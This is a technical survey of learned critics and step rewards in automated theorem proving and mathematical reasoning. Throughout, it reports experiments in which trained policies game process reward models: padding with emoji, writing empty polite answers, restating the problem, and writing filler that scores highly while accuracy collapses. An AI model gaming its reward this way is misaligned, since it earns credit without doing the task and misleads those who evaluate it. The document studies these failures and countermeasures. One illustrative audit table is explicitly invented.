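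For hard problems, Aristotle continues the loop at test time. It attempts the main theorem together with many lemmas that its informal reasoning system suggests. If the theorem remains unproved, Aristotle retrains the model on traces from these searches and tries again. According to *Aristotle*, this solved difficult problems that the base model could not solve with the same search budget. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

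Until the prover proves the main theorem, its searches on that theorem can yield proofs only of lemmas and intermediate goals. If the critic's usual labelling rule also applies at test time, it may label states on the right route as failures because the prover hasn't finished proving them yet. Retraining could then steer the next search away from that route. *Aristotle* doesn't report whether this happens.

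AlphaProof's version trains on variants of the hard problem, according to Chen and Jiang. A language model writes simpler, more general or analogous versions, and the prover practises on these and the original, sometimes for days. The policy can imitate proofs of easier variants before it can prove the original. The main training uses about 80 million Lean statements, translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Some translations are wrong, but the system can still learn from proving or disproving them. It prioritises problems it has not solved or solves only some of the time.

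### What proof rates reveal about the critic

A direct test of the loop would measure the critic's error in each round on the states that the current policy reaches. This error is missing from the accounts of training by Polu and colleagues, Lample and colleagues, Kripner and Straka, and Wang and colleagues, from the one in *Aristotle*, and from Chen and Jiang's account of AlphaProof. These works mostly report how many theorems the prover proves, and Wang and colleagues add detailed records of proof length, tactics and computing time.

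Wang and colleagues report that, in the final prover's successful searches, the average value at the theorem is −9.9 and the average proof has 16.5 tactics. This difference doesn't show that the critic is too optimistic, because the value counts only the hardest branch and averages over many visits during the search, whereas the length counts every tactic in the proof.

The proof rate is a poor substitute for measuring the critic's accuracy, because it also depends on the policy. *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025), which studies a similar loop in a prover called plCoP, cites earlier experiments in which the critic had only a minor effect and most of the gain from learning came from the policy. The paper therefore trains only the policy. When the critic has so little effect, it could become much less accurate between rounds while the number of proved theorems continued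 to rise.

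## Learned step rewards in informal mathematical reasoning

Researchers have often used a learned critic's score as a reward after each step in mathematics written in ordinary prose rather than in a proof assistant. These critics, called process reward models, score each step of a solution. Some learn from human labels whether a step is correct. Others learn from trial completions how likely the solution is to reach the right answer, which makes them progress critics. The outcome reward comes from a program that checks only whether the final answer matches a known one.

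### Better at first, then worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before its results get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of responses to general instructions. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked the large model's score.

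It did this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's output has changed since the start. The true scores then fit two simple curves:

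best-of-n: true score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. But the divergence grows slowly with n. Choosing among 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 gives only 10. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. A search that ranks a frozen policy's tactics is closer to best-of-n in this respect.

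Random error can't explain the fall in true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if the small model's score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, optimisation would select partly for noise but the true score would still keep rising. The small models must therefore have made more harmful errors, such as errors that many responses share. More training comparisons and larger reward models both improved true scores.

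These rewards scored whole responses rather than steps, and they were checked against another model's scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that optimise the policy directly, without a reward model. CuDIP's training on pairs of tactics is a method of this kind.

### Paid by the step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added step scores from a process reward model to the outcome reward. They trained the process reward model on automatic labels. A 7-billion-parameter model generated eight completions from each step of a sampled solution, and the step was labeled correct if any completion reached the right answer. They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point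 for each step.

The policy learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern." (scored 0.98) and "Establish formula." (0.96), followed by single words and emoji, which still received small positive scores. The attempt received 146.42 points in total, as much as 29 correct answers would receive.

Many of these scores may have been correct. The problem is as solvable after "Understand pattern." as it was before, so the step should get a high score under this labelling rule. The mistake is using the raw score as the reward for every step, as in the earlier example with `symmetry`.

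The table gives accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the model's most likely answer and with sampled answers.

| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome and raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Outcome and normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Outcome and normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
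| Outcome and clipped scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome and score differences | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome, clipped scores and differences | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Training for one epoch with the raw scores left the model much worse than before. Normalising the scores only delayed the decline. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both a fixed penalty per step and an average over steps could still reward padding more than the correct solution.

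### Clipping, differences and minimums

Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score r and removes anything above zero:

payment = min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, the step "Understand pattern." gets a reward of 0, and an emoji scored at 0.2 gets −0.7. No step can have a positive reward, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer increases its total reward.

The difference method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, which is the reverse of a potential-based shaping reward. But the second-to-last step receives its full score, and the last step receives nothing. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the four rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to the first step's score.

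The effect of rewarding a falling score depends on how training assigns credit. A step's score is subtracted in the previous step's reward and added in its own. Training credits a step only with rewards from that step onward, so it counts the addition but not the subtraction. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score once, plus the outcome. This stops padding, but the invariance theorem for shaping rewards doesn't apply, and a policy could still learn to write individual steps that the critic overrates.

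Once clipping and differences together had closed the exploit, the step scores helped a little. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, they improved on outcome-only training by 0.4 to 1.8 points when answers were sampled. When the most likely answer was used instead, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame training collapse on the usual practice of adding up future rewards. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of solutions with human labels for each step, and used it to train three Qwen models. With summed scores, the policy learned to write introductory "thinking" steps, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where mistakes lowered the score. Training collapsed at training step 25, with or without an outcome reward. By step 80, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter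 mathematics model had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

Their alternative credits a step with the lowest score from that step onward:

return at step t = min(r_t, …, r_n) up to the worst step, and 0 after it

Adding a reasoning step can never raise the minimum reward across steps. The mathematics model now trained stably for more than 200 training steps and reached 49.3%. The next table shows each run's average accuracy on five benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

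| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Outcome only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only, minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, with known answers for 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. The combined reward did best for all three models. But its five-point lead over outcome-only training in the middle column comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the two averages differ by less than one point.

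### Saying almost nothing

Removing steps can never lower the minimum step score, so the minimum rule removes the incentive to pad solutions but creates one to write as little as possible. Every run that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone eventually failed this way, with the main example failing at training step 270. The policy answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rates a polite opening as acceptable even if no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable when current process reward models are the only source of reward.

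Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a hard American competition, using only a process reward model's scores. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is designed to find the first wrong step, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates. By then the policy's accuracy was 0%. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," a sentence that contains no mistake.

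The policy instead wrote elaborate wrong solutions when it was rewarded by a Skywork model that estimates the chance of success. Its reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had earned the reward, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the original policy, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% survived rewording but may not reflect better reasoning, because it did not produce correct answers. The policy could hardly solve these problems before training, so the experiment doesn't show that training destroyed an existing skill.

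Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) document such a loss in *PAPO*. Their judge, a 20-billion-parameter language model, compares each whole solution with a reference solution and gives its reasoning a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on these scores first rose to 44.0% accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. From training step 300, its solutions kept getting longer. After step 600, its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the judge's scores reached 1.0, and it ended up writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

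By early 2025, process reward models had a poor reputation as training rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that the report on DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model trained with outcome rewards, lists process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. They also cite the report on the danger of reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

### Good rankers that make bad rewards

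The usual tests of a critic did not predict these failures. At the time, the reward model of Cheng and colleagues had the best published average score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. When the reward model was used to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, the chosen answer was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer. But training on its summed scores collapsed after 25 steps.

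Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained two reward models from the same language model on the same solutions. One learned from human marks, while the other learned without marks to place the first error where the language model's own probabilities made it most plausible. The two ranked solutions almost equally well. The top-ranked of eight solutions was correct 60.0% of the time with the supervised model and 60.1% with the unsupervised one.

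When the minimum rule was used to compute rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the supervised reward model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, while training with the unsupervised one finished with no sign of reward hacking. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the supervised run lasted several hundred updates before it collapsed. The unsupervised run again finished, and averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, four points more than outcome-only training. So training without any outcome reward doesn't always fail within a run of ordinary length. But on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the policy exploited both reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why the unsupervised model is more robust.

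Resistance to constructed attacks is also a poor guide to whether a reward model will withstand training. Tiwari and colleagues also searched by computer for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. These strings raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but lowered the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Yet the trained policy defeated Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B within 100 updates, using a method the attack had not tried.

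A step reward also needs to distinguish between alternative next steps from the same point. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether value networks can do this. Their value network, trained alongside the policy, accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, which is good by the standard measure. They took five possible next steps from the same point and estimated the true chance of success after each by completing the solution 256 times. For most of training, the network picked the best of the five hardly more often than chance. It also often gave high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded.

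Both results can be true if most of the variation is between easy and hard problems, which a network can tell apart without judging any step. Most steps hardly change the chance of success, so the differences that matter for a step reward are small. Errors also grew towards the end of solutions, where the text is less like the training data. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the network with the average result of nine completions from each state, training overtook its previous best accuracy in a third to two thirds of the time, although each update took longer.

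### Rewarding the change

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step should earn the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself. They measure this change with a separate helper policy, which they call a prover although it writes ordinary prose. The credit for a step is

the policy's own chance of success after the step + α · (helper's chance after the step − helper's chance before it)

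The helper has to differ from the policy being trained. If the bonus used the policy's own chances of success, it would repeat what outcome training already computes and leave the update unchanged. The helper should also be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of success after one step and 30% after another. A helper that makes four attempts and keeps any success has chances of 34% and 76%, which widens the gap from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97% and almost 100%, which barely distinguishes the steps.

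The clearest early success for a learned progress reward came from training a model to predict the helper's changes, then using its predictions as rewards to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their accuracy was over 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone, and they matched that baseline with about a sixth as many samples. The predictor stayed fixed throughout training, even though the policy soon became stronger than the helper.

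When the reward for a step was the helper's chance of solving the problem from there, the policy learned to exploit it. The policy began every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" in capital letters, continued in capitals, and often got the answer wrong. In one example, it wrote the right formula for choosing 4 people out of 25 but gave 104,005 instead of 12,650. A helper that can solve the problem can also solve it after a restatement, so the useless step earned a high reward. The habit did not appear when the reward was the change in the helper's chance, which is close to zero for a restatement.

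Rewarding changes can still be unsafe. The formula credits each step only with its own change, so a step into an overrated state would keep its bonus even if later predictions fell. The method worked because the predictor was good enough on the steps this policy generated, which the invariance theorem does not guarantee.

More recent successes also limit what a step can earn. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) credits each step with only its own score, not those of later steps, so padding a solution with extra steps does not accumulate reward. To compare several process reward models, it trained the same policy with each, using the same rule for assigning credit, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. Training with the paper's new reward model gave accuracy 2.1 points higher on average than training with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and only the new model improved substantially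 on outcome-only training. Three others did worse than outcome-only training, and a conventional supervised model left the policy less accurate than before training.

Tan and colleagues use their judge only to compare correct solutions with one another, so a wrong answer can't earn anything for its reasoning. The best result on OlympiadBench rose from 46.3% with the outcome reward to 51.3% with this method, even though the same judge had ruined training when used on its own. But like the Lean training that never gives a failed proof positive credit, this method can't reward a promising attempt that fails.

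### What carries over to proof assistants

A proof assistant blocks some of these exploits outright, but others have a legal equivalent.

| Exploit in prose | Nearest equivalent in Lean |
|---|---|
| Emoji or single words as steps | Lean reports an error |
| "Thank you.", or an empty answer | The goal stays open, so there is no outcome reward |
| Repeating a correct but useless step | Using `symmetry` over and over, or proving 0 = 0 many times, runs without error |
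| Restating the problem | `show` followed by the current goal runs without error |
| A confident false claim | Lean rejects a false proof of it, but `have` can introduce the claim as a new goal |

Lean already checks whether each step is valid, so a model trained to detect incorrect steps would add little to a prover. The results of Cheng and colleagues and of Gadetsky and colleagues come from such models, which makes them less relevant than they first appear. Models that estimate the chance of success are a better comparison, as in the padding experiment, the Skywork runs and the work of Setlur and colleagues. Using the estimate itself as the reward failed each time, while using the change in the estimate worked.

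The policy also has less room to influence a critic through style if the critic reads only the tactic state. It can't write persuasive prose around a goal, though it does choose the claims it introduces with `have`. A critic that reads the tactic history does see the policy's own text. Even without a learned critic to mislead, the number of valid tactics can grow greatly while the number of proofs hardly changes, as LeanListener, the prover trained to close goals, shows.

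The exact final check is only a partial safeguard. It prevents a wrong proof from earning the outcome reward, whereas an answer checker accepts a lucky guess. But Cheng and colleagues traced one sudden collapse to long, repetitive solutions with correct answers, and Lean would likewise accept a correct proof padded with useless tactics. The padding experiment included an outcome reward from the start, but the step scores outweighed it.

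When every attempt at a theorem fails, the check gives them all the same result, so the prover is in effect training on the critic's scores alone. Step rewards are supposed to help on exactly these theorems. The closest informal parallel is the Skywork run, in which the policy almost never found a right answer but still learned to raise its score.

Dead ends are probably more severe in Lean than in prose. A model that writes a false equation in prose can notice and correct it, so most unfinished solutions can still succeed. After a misplaced `exfalso` in Lean, the attempt can succeed only if the model backtracks. The reward exploits found in prose mostly involve steps that change nothing or text that doesn't address the problem. None of these experiments measured how readily a policy learns to take a single high-scoring step that makes success impossible.

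## Countermeasures and how far they have been tested

Changing how the critic's score is converted into a reward removes some of these exploits. Clipping and minimum-form rewards stop padding, bounded products remove the reward gained by opening trivial goals, and score differences can leave the best policy unchanged. Training only on completed proofs never rewards a dead end. But none of these methods makes the critic better at recognising unprovable goals. Other measures try to correct the critic or keep the policy in states where the critic is still accurate. Provers already use several of these, but experiments rarely show how much each one helps.

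### Disproofs as labels

A critic trained only on finished proofs has no false goals in its training data, so the obvious remedy is to add some. The safest source is a disproof, which is a proof of the goal's negation. The negation has to cover the goal's variables and hypotheses. For the goal x < 0 with an arbitrary integer x, the correct negation is that some integer x satisfies 0 ≤ x. Trying to prove 0 ≤ x for arbitrary x would not work, because that is also false for some x. According to Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof has a custom tactic that moves all hypotheses back into the statement before negating it. Applied to the goal a ≤ b ⊢ False, it gives the claim that some a and b satisfy a ≤ b.

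Lean's kernel can check a disproof like any other proof, and the result holds for every prover and every search budget. A failed search is evidence only about the prover that ran it. AlphaProof's results on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems show how often a short search can miss a proof. It solved 33.2% of them with two minutes per problem on one TPU (Google's AI chip), 43.7% with 12 hours, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of extra training on variants of each problem. Experts translated these competition problems into Lean, so nearly all of them should have proofs. Labelling every failed two-minute search as 0 would therefore have mislabelled about two thirds of them.

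Disproving one goal also shows that the whole tactic state is unprovable, because the prover would have to prove every goal in it. The previous state may still be provable. For example, after `apply mul_nonneg`, a counterexample to 0 ≤ a shows that the lemma was the wrong choice, but the original goal 0 ≤ a · b is still provable. The two states make a useful training pair, with the false state ranked below the one it came from. The comparisons used to train InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic include no such pairs, but disproofs would supply them.

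*Aristotle* describes a search that looks for proofs and disproofs together. In every state with a single goal, the search has an extra move that replaces the goal with its negation. If the search proves the negation, it can drop the original state. The critic's negative examples include unproved states as well as disproved ones. Some of the unproved states will be provable, so training on them could make the critic score routes too low when a better prover could finish them. The description of the method doesn't compare this critic with one trained without negative examples, so the benefit is unknown. The search also spends time trying to prove the negations of true goals, which can't succeed. The extra move is unavailable when goals share an undetermined value, as in 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5.

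During training, AlphaProof randomly assigns each search to prove or disprove its statement, and it does not retry statements it has disproved. As Hubert and colleagues describe it, the critic learns from a disproof how far the negation is from being proved, but training does not add the original goal as a negative example. Still, when a language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers to the 2024 Olympiad problems that ask for one, AlphaProof rapidly refuted the vast majority of the wrong ones.

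Disproofs would also help CARTS. Yang and colleagues use a similarity filter to avoid wrong labels, but it probably removes pairs such as 3 · 3 = 16 and 4 · 4 = 16, which a critic most needs to tell apart. If the false goal were disproved, the system could safely keep the pair.

### Faster ways to find counterexamples

Searching for a disproof of every doubtful goal takes a lot of compute, and testing values is often enough. Lean's `plausible` tactic generates random values for the variables, skips those that violate the hypotheses, and checks whether the statement holds for the rest. In an example from its documentation, *Plausible.Tactic*, it finds the counterexample 258 to the claim that every even number is below 100. It should quickly refute simple integer goals such as 0 ≤ a with the hypotheses a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0.

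Passing the test is only weak evidence that a statement is correct. By default, the tool stops after 100 successful examples. If a statement fails for 1% of the values drawn, 100 independent tests miss the error 37% of the time. If only one draw in a thousand satisfies the hypotheses, finding 100 usable examples takes about 100,000 draws, and the tool may stop before finding them. It must also be able to generate values of the right type and decide by computation whether the statement holds for them. *Plausible*, the package's page on Reservoir, explains that users must write extra code for types they define themselves.

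When all its tests pass, `plausible` acts like `admit`, which closes the goal without proving it. The final check would reject the finished proof, but a step reward for closing goals would already have counted the closed goal as progress. A training system should therefore run `plausible` separately and not let the policy use it as a tactic.

Isabelle, another proof assistant, has two such tools, Quickcheck and Nitpick. *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL*, by Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, describes both. Quickcheck uses a compiler to evaluate formulas quickly on concrete values. Nitpick uses a Boolean satisfiability solver to look for a small finite model in which the statement is false. For statements about an unspecified type, the default limit is ten elements, according to the Isabelle manual. Nitpick approximates infinite types with finite subsets, as Blanchette and Nipkow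 explain in *Nitpick*.

That approximation can produce false alarms. On the Isabelle users' mailing list, van Rijnswou and Holub discuss a provable lemma about fractions for which Nitpick reports a counterexample with a = b = 2. Nitpick's small model of the rational numbers left 2/2 without a definite value, so the tool did not evaluate it to 1. A critic trained on unconfirmed reports would learn to treat some true goals as false. The proof assistant should confirm each counterexample before it becomes a label.

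Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Disprove* that the complexity of higher-order logic limits tools of this kind. They train one language model to propose a counterexample and another to prove in Lean that it works. They make training problems by removing a hypothesis from a theorem, as in the `clear` example. From 321,929 theorems they made 575,039 candidate problems, some of which are still true because the theorem did not need the removed hypothesis. After training, the models refuted about 54% of 3,000 held-out candidates within nine attempts.

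The refuted goals would make good negative examples for a critic, because each differs from a true theorem only by a missing hypothesis. At the same success rate, the full set would yield about 310,000 such goals. But Li and colleagues train models to find counterexamples and do not train a critic, so the effect on a critic is untested. The goals also come from edited theorems, so they may differ from the false goals a policy learns to reach.

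A second test, which is closer to that case, uses about 3,000 reasoning steps from another system's attempts at problems. The trained models refuted 295 steps within nine attempts, compared with 234 for the best existing model. The number of false steps is unknown, so these figures don't show how many the models missed. The two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues expect larger ones to do better.

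Their training also includes a partial reward. Any counterexample must violate the hypothesis they removed, since otherwise the original theorem would apply. A candidate therefore gets a weight of 0.2 if Lean accepts a proof that this hypothesis can fail, and another 0.8 if Lean accepts a proof of the full counterexample. For example, removing the hypothesis from 0 < x ⊢ 0 < x + 1 leaves 0 < x + 1. The candidate x = 0 can get only the 0.2, while x = −1 can get both weights. The models refuted about 49% of the held-out candidates in one attempt with the partial reward, compared with 43% without it. Unlike a critic's estimate, the partial reward depends on a proof that Lean has checked. It still has a loophole, because the proof does not have to use the candidate that the first model proposed.

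### QEDCartographer's two buffers

QEDCartographer's critic learns partly from its own estimates, so an error in one state can spread to the states before it. Suppose a goal is three steps from its proof and the next state is two steps away. With γ = 0.9, their correct values are 0.73 and 0.81. If the critic scores the next state at 0.95, the update rule gives the first goal a target of 0.86, and the critic learns to overrate that goal too.

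To limit this, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues keep a buffer with the length of the shortest known proof of each goal. Every training batch includes examples from this buffer, which repeatedly move the estimate back toward the correct target of 0.73. This requires little more than extra storage. But the buffer contains only goals with proofs, so it can't directly correct the score of an unprovable goal.

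A second buffer holds the goals that get a target of 0 because every suggested tactic produced an error. These labels take almost no extra compute, because the prover has already run the tactics, and they cause little trouble while the tactic predictor stays fixed. If the system also trains the policy on the critic's score, they could penalize provable goals, because the policy would learn to avoid any goal labelled 0 and a later version that could prove it might never attempt it. To reduce this risk, the system could delete a 0 label as soon as any search proves the goal, and retest the other goals in the buffer after each large change in the policy. Goals labelled 0 because they were disproved would need neither precaution.

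Sanchez-Stern and colleagues tested the effect of training on goals from inside longer proofs, but they did not test the critic without either buffer.

### Labels from the current policy

Retraining the critic as the policy changes helps only if the new data includes the states the critic now overrates. Wu and colleagues retrain InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic after each round on a growing set of successful proofs. This keeps the critic up to date with new styles of proof, but the training data leaves out any dead end that made a whole search fail.

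A better sample would include states from all of the current policy's attempts, including the failures, labelled by new searches and disproofs. CuDIP comes closest, but its states come from existing proofs. The searches would take most of the compute, which the system can reduce by labelling only a small sample weighted toward high-scoring states, where errors do the most damage. None of the training experiments described here compares a critic updated in this way with a frozen one while the critic's score is used to reward the policy.

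### Pessimistic scores and limits on drift

Critics trained on different samples of the data may not all overrate the same states, so the system can use their average score or a more pessimistic figure, such as the lowest. In the earlier example with eight equally good states, the highest score was about 0.14 too high when the critic's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging three critics reduces this error to 0.08 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.12 if half of the error variance is common to all three.

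Critics that all lack the same kind of data are likely to make the same errors. Three critics trained only on finished proofs would probably all place the false goal 3 · 3 = 16 one step from completion, so taking the lowest of their scores would not help. Combining provers is easier because a proof assistant can check their finished proofs. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues compare their system with Diva, which combines 62 proof tools and relies on Coq to identify any correct proof among the results. This kind of check cannot settle a disagreement between critics about an unfinished proof.

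Each additional critic must score every state, which adds computation. Pessimism also lowers the scores of useful but unfamiliar states, such as those that follow a new auxiliary lemma. AlphaProof, Aristotle, NanoProof and QEDCartographer each use a single critic, so their results don't test this countermeasure.

A limit on drift keeps the policy close to an earlier version, usually through a penalty for changing its output probabilities. LeanListener's training includes such a penalty, but its reward comes from Lean, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would protect against a critic's errors. Some evidence suggests that a mild limit is not enough. The frozen copy of the original policy in the DPO loss is meant to restrain drift, yet ReProver still drifted badly when trained on fixed pairs.

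The right limit is also hard to choose in advance. Too tight a limit stops the policy from learning new kinds of proof. On the reinforcement learning curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted, the true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Estimating the constants α and β requires true scores for several versions of the policy. No one has tested whether such a curve also describes provers trained on a progress critic.

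### Working on the hardest goal first

AlphaProof, like Aristotle, prioritizes the goal that seems hardest. This adds almost no computation, since it only changes the order of the work. Lample and colleagues' objection still applies, because a false goal that the critic overrates seems easy and is therefore tried later.

AlphaProof's search does return to easy-looking goals eventually. It chooses the goal with the highest value of

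(1 − Q) + c · √N / (k · (1 + n))

where Q is close to 1 for a goal that seems easy, n is the number of visits to the goal, N is the total for all goals in the state, k is the number of goals, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose a true goal has Q = 0.4, a false one has Q = 0.9, and c = 1. If these values stay the same, the search visits the true goal three times and then turns to the false one. The visit is more useful if the search can also try to prove the negation there, as in Aristotle. Both systems solve hard problems, but that is evidence for the system as a whole and not for this rule in particular. The rule also makes a difference to training only if the resulting failures or disproofs become labels for the critic.

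### An audit for exploitation

Proof rates alone can't show whether any of these measures works. A direct audit would compare the critic's scores with provability at several points in training:

1. Save the policy and the critic before training and at regular intervals.
2. Run each saved policy on the same held-out theorems, and record every state it reaches, including those in failed attempts.
3. Group the states by the score that the critic gave them at the time, and draw the same number from each group.
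4. Run a large search on each goal and on its negation, with the same prover and budget throughout. The audited critic must not guide this search.
5. Count a state as proved if the search proves all its goals, as disproved if it disproves any of them, and otherwise as undecided.

Goals that share an undetermined value have to stay together, and their joint negation is that no value makes them all provable. If a critic predicts steps, the audit would first convert its prediction into a score between 0 and 1.

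The following numbers are invented. They describe 200 states from the highest score group, 0.8 to 1, at each of three points.

| | Before training | After 5,000 updates | After 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all visited states in this group | 10% | 22% | 41% |
| Average score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Proved | 82% | 69% | 48% |
| Disproved | 6% | 19% | 39% |
| Undecided | 12% | 12% | 13% |
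| Gap between score and proved fraction | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Held-out theorems proved | 40% | 41% | 40% |

The policy reaches high-scoring states four times as often as before, but a smaller fraction of them are provable and the proof rate has not changed. Exploitation would produce this pattern. The undecided states can't explain the wider gap, because even if all of them were provable, the final gap would be 0.29, far above the initial 0.06. With 200 states per group, sampling error in the proved fraction is only about three percentage points.

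If the undecided share rose instead of the disproved share, the policy might be reaching states that are too hard for the audit's prover. If the gap grew while the proof rate also rose, the critic would be getting less accurate, but its reward might still be useful overall. If both stayed flat, that would suggest the reward is harmless but doesn't help. Training a second policy in the same way, but with outcome rewards only, would show how much of the gap comes from ordinary changes during training.

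Many critics estimate the current policy's chance of success, which can be low even for a provable state. The gap can therefore understate how much such a critic overrates dead ends. The disproved fraction avoids this problem because no policy can prove a false goal. Running the saved policy several times from each sampled state would also measure that policy's chance of success.

A large laboratory has enough compute to run the searches. Five score groups at three points give 3,000 states. With an average of 1.5 goals per state, the audit needs 9,000 searches, because each goal's negation is searched too. These would take about 12 TPU days at AlphaProof's smallest budget of two TPU minutes per search, or 4,500 TPU days at 12 TPU hours per search. The larger figure is about 6% of the 80,000 TPU days that Hubert and colleagues used for the main training.

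NanoProof would suit a smaller version of the experiment. Kripner and Straka have released its code, data and weights, and its reinforcement learning phase took 45 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, plus two machines running Lean. Its interface can restart a proof from any intermediate state, which the audit requires. Its critic learns only from successful proofs, so it is likely to overrate some states. The experimenters would have to add the critic's score as a reward, since NanoProof learns by imitating its own proofs. They would also need a stronger prover for the audit, because NanoProof solves only about half of MiniF2F's test problems. Training a second version with disproved goals in the critic's data would directly test the first of these countermeasures.
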